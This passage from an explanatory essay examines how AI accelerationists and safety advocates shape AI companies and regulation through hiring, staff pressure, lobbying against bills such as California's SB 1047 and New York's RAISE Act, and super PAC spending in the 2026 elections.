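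However, hiring matters more than departures at a company that grows this fast. OpenAI had 770 employees during the board crisis and about 4,500 in March 2026. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would have made up only 17% of the staff.

### Creed, pay and the best models

Founders rarely reject applicants openly for their views on AI risk, but applicants can choose founders whose views they share. Anthropic's job adverts stress its mission of making AI safe and beneficial, which is likely to attract people worried about AI and put off some accelerationists. Verdon told John Greer on Hsu's podcast that former "doomers" often write to him that they have cheered up, and that some started a company instead of joining an AI safety laboratory. If that is common, e/acc may affect hiring mostly by drawing people away from safety work. But his evidence is the messages he receives, and people he failed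 to persuade are less likely to write.

Retention figures are consistent with employees' beliefs having a modest effect on where they work. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's engineers were also eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. A shared mission could explain this, but so could the rapid rise in the value of Anthropic's shares. Google DeepMind's retention rate was almost as high, even though it lacks Anthropic's reputation for caution.

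Pay can persuade people to change employers. In 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and Meta did hire several leading OpenAI researchers. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became Meta AI's chief scientist and later signed the July statement with a warning about "unprecedented social and safety risks". Meta also offered its recruits enormous computing power, so we can't tell how much money influenced his move. But his case shows that someone can be worried about AI and still join a company with a weaker reputation for safety.

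Sellers of AI training material compete for the same people. Mechanize, for example, has advertised for an alignment specialist. An engineer worried about AI risk might apply for the salary or in the hope of making models safer, and an unworried one could take the job because the work is interesting.

Most researchers therefore seem to decide whether to join a frontier laboratory at all based on pay and the chance to work on the best models. Their beliefs probably matter more when they choose between laboratories with similar pay and models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Beliefs also matter for the few who give up a fortune to leave and for those who would never apply.

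### Whether staff can restrain a founder

In the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's employees overturned the board's decision to fire Altman in five days by threatening together to leave. The threat worked because the company was worth little without them and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. AI researchers could in principle use the same threat to force a founder to delay a dangerous model. But restoring Altman protected the employees' shares, whereas a long delay would probably reduce their value, so it would be much harder to get 97% of them to sign a letter demanding one.

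Staff have had some success on other issues. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when it faced far stronger competition in AI than in 2018.

A year later, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wanted to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against one another. OpenAI still announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, though the protest may have improved the terms. It said the deal contained similar limits, and it tightened the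 wording on surveillance after further criticism.

Formal authority gives staff a better chance of prevailing. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, its head of safety, could point to test results and company standards, so she didn't need hundreds of colleagues to threaten to resign. Altman could presumably have overruled her, but only by going against written standards while Congress was watching.

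A founder with firm control and little patience for objections is harder to restrain. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an employee testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had called him a "jackass" when the employee challenged him over AI safety. Musk has feared AI for longer than almost any other founder, so founders who share an employee's fear evidently don't always listen.

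## Investors, lobbying and the rules that bind every developer

A safety law binds every developer it covers, whatever the founder and staff believe, while employees can restrain only their own company. An investor who helps defeat such a law also frees companies he doesn't own. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has been the most prominent accelerationist investor in fights over these laws. It argues that they mainly protect large companies from small ones.

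### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often to keep out competitors. In June 2023, four months before his manifesto, Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, which the economist Bruce Yandle had made famous. As Fortune (2023) retells it, the Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining America, while the bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of big AI companies, who would profit from rules that start-ups can't afford to follow.

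In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out a political programme for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They described bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

Safety rules could favor large AI companies even if AI is dangerous and everyone who supports the rules only wants to prevent a catastrophe. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. If lawyers, tests and audits cost $2 million a year, they take up 20% of a start-up's $10 million budget but only 0.02% of a $10 billion one. The start-up might close or sell itself to a larger rival.

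Sam Altman gave accelerationists a good example for their theory of regulatory capture in 2023, when he recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of ability. Fortune (2023) noted that he also said he opposed regulatory capture. Later proposals fit the theory less well.

| Proposal | Prominent supporters | Prominent opponents | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, 2023 | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz | Developers of models above a set level of ability |
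| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic (after changes), xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Donors to Leading the Future | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |

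OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they probably wouldn't have done if big companies had designed it to protect themselves. Someone who believes the capture theory could answer that companies like only the rules they write themselves, which would explain why OpenAI wanted licences in 2023 and opposed a state bill a year later. But the three state measures also exempt nearly all start-ups from their main duties, so they can't impose the crushing costs that Andreessen and Horowitz describe.

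The bill's rules could still hurt start-ups indirectly. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024) that a developer might test a model properly and still be liable after somebody else modified it. A company like Meta might then stop releasing the open weights that small companies build on. The exemptions don't address this objection, which Surman raised even though he supports AI regulation in general.

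Andreessen Horowitz managed $42 billion in 2024, and its investments include Mistral, Character.AI and OpenAI. Its arguments on behalf of small companies may be sound, but it would also gain if the large companies it partly owns faced fewer rules.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to make frontier developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required them to test their largest models for dangerous abilities, take reasonable care to prevent mass harm and publish the conditions under which they would shut a model down. A new state board would have overseen them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments much of this voluntarily, as Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out, but the bill would have let the state enforce it.

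Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site warned that the bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, run by the e/acc supporter Garry Tan, also lobbied against the bill. Both houses of the legislature still passed it, by 49 votes to 15 and 29 to 9.

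California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Marc Andreessen thanked him for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

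Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, ridiculed Newsom's first reason, because hardly any of the bill's opponents wanted tougher rules for small models. It suspects he was doing a favour for wealthy allies. Ron Conway, an investor who lobbied against SB 1047, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Members of Congress had cited criticism of the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, and the blog notes that she had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. These links are real, but they don't show that Newsom acted because of money, and the blog's account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

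Even this hostile account calls Andreessen Horowitz only one of several major opponents, and perhaps not the most influential. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi all opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California argued that methods for making AI safe were still "in their infancy". Newsom might well have vetoed the bill even without the accelerationists' campaign. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which suggests he objected more to the strength of SB 1047 than to regulating AI at all.

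### The federal turn in 2025

Accelerationists had more success in Washington. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July, the White House published a plan to speed up data centre construction and remove regulations. The plan was not purely e/acc, because it also directed agencies to test frontier models for national security threats and to support research on controlling AI.

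At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to revoke Biden's order. Andreessen and Horowitz didn't back him until July 2024, so their support can't explain the promise. They may have had more influence through the people Trump appointed, since officials who already hold accelerationist views don't need a lobbyist to persuade them. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI.

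The administration and its allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI. Overriding state laws with a federal law is called preemption. Supporters of preemption argue that a small company selling the same model everywhere would find it very hard to comply with fifty different sets of rules. This is a good argument for one national standard, but a much weaker one for Congress removing the state rules without replacing them.

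In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn, then left it out. In an executive order in December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had still not passed preemption by the November 2026 elections.

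The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia criticized AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. Accelerationists evidently had enough influence to get an executive order, but they could not get a majority in Congress, even with their money and their allies in the White House.

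### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly and a former software engineer, co-wrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to a rewrite based largely on California's SB 53.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed with the governor |
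|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent more than $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of mass harm was unreasonable | No such ban |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
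| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

The most important provision lost was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the original bill, a court could have ruled that a company should not have released a model. The final law relies mainly on companies to disclose what they do.

That August, accelerationist donors had formed a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. They named Bores as its first target in November, a month before Hochul signed the bill. The timing makes it plausible that the threat of more spending encouraged her to weaken it. But Newsom had signed SB 53 in September, giving Hochul a ready-made law that companies would have to follow in California from January, and Trump issued his order against state AI laws little more than a week before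 she signed. Nobody has shown which of these mattered most. The changes also made the law more uniform across states, which both Andreessen Horowitz and companies that support regulation wanted.

### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future started with around $100 million in money and pledges. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim more bluntly as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

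Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million could be a sincere gift to a cause or a sensible business expense. If tighter rules reduced the value of a $42 billion portfolio by 1%, the loss would be more than eight times the $50 million, though the firm's investors would bear most of it.

Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. Both networks accept some rules, especially to protect children, so they agree more than their advertisements suggest. They disagree most about whether a federal standard should replace state laws.

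AI-focused groups fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, while three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives several reasons to doubt that Leading the Future defeated Bores. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores' allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. The attacks may have cost Bores some votes, but they made him much better known. Above all, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both sides that he would not take his cues from them, so even if the money changed the winner,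 it did not get Leading the Future a friendlier member of Congress.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state might read about the $8 million and decide not to propose a law. This is the best argument that Leading the Future had an effect, but that effect is almost impossible to measure because nobody records the bills that politicians were afraid to propose. Spending by the other side weakens the threat, since the same legislator can see that regulation can also attract wealthy supporters.

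### The November 2026 midterms

After the Manhattan primary, the AI networks became more cautious. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its biggest bet on a competitive race was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million. On the day Graham lost, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

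A super PAC can look successful by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Such spending may earn a politician's gratitude, but it rarely changes who sits in Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

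The results are also a poor measure of what voters think about accelerationism, because many of the advertisements did not mention it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two advertisements funded by Leading the Future's network, one praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the network spent about $372,000 on the Texas advertisement, which never explicitly mentioned AI, and that the candidate, Chris Gober, won his primary. The contradictory messages are consistent with Andreessen and Horowitz's promise to ignore party.

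White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) counts $79 million of AI spending across 68 seats, by both sides of the regulation debate. Public First also had mixed results. A Republican it opposed in Colorado lost, but the candidate it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that the groups in favour of faster AI struggled to turn money into victories. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left, which it can spend on later races.

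### Sacks's challenge to the laboratories

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, when he was still in government, saying it was using fear to promote state laws that hurt start-ups. In September 2026 he renewed the charge by challenging the leading laboratories to slow down at once, since they needed no law to do so.

Whether a company will slow down alone is a clever test of its sincerity, because doing so would cost it money, while asking for a law costs very little. Anyone who doubts Amodei's sincerity should want to see Anthropic slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra count in the companies' favour, though neither gave up its place among the leaders.

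But a company can fail the test and still be sincere if it fears falling behind a less careful rival. Factory owners who wanted to end child labour faced the same problem, because those who stopped first had higher costs than those who continued.

The details of a proposed law are a good guide to its supporters' motives. A limit on the speed of AI development would mainly restrain leading developers such as Anthropic, whereas a licence available only to existing laboratories would fully justify Sacks's suspicion. As an investor in technology companies, Sacks also has a financial interest in the question, but this does not weaken his argument.

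### The September 2026 backlash and who paid for it

Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew immediate responses online. Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon post supporting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Others attacked the evaluator METR or called safety groups a front for the large laboratories.

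Johnston argues that much of this campaign came from people with a stake in the result. He names accounts linked to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and two other groups that oppose regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, also took part. Johnston shows that these accounts spread the same attacks, but he doesn't show that anyone paid for them, and people who agree often share the same posts without being told to. The critics without known industry ties included a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as marketing.

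Johnston runs the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so he belongs to the movement under attack. That is a reason to check how he chose the accounts, but it doesn't make the links he found less real.

Accelerationists say the safety movement also depends on rich donors with interests in AI, and this is largely true. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has paid for a large share of AI safety research and advocacy through his foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit related to the super PAC network. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's donations on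 elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to Public First.

Rogelberg cites figures showing that by late June, groups that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by their opponents. Safety advocates therefore can't claim that all the industry money opposed them. But the size of a donation isn't evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Tobacco companies paid for misleading research on smoking, and governments and charities paid for much of the research that exposed its dangers, but scientists still had to settle the question from the evidence.

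### The rules by January 2027

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The US federal government has no comparable law. It has only the voluntary testing in Trump's June order and older powers such as the export controls it used against Anthropic.

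These rules apply to developers whether or not their founders believe AI is dangerous. They mostly require companies to assess risks, disclose what they are doing and keep the promises they publish. Neither state law limits how fast a company can develop AI, requires government permission before a release, or includes the stronger parts of SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. Accelerationists failed to keep the states from regulating frontier AI, but the surviving laws require little that a well-run laboratory wasn't already doing.

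The fines are also small. The RAISE Act applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company at that minimum takes in about every 18 hours. Companies may worry more about publicity, since an incident report can reach customers and lawyers who would not otherwise have heard about the problem.
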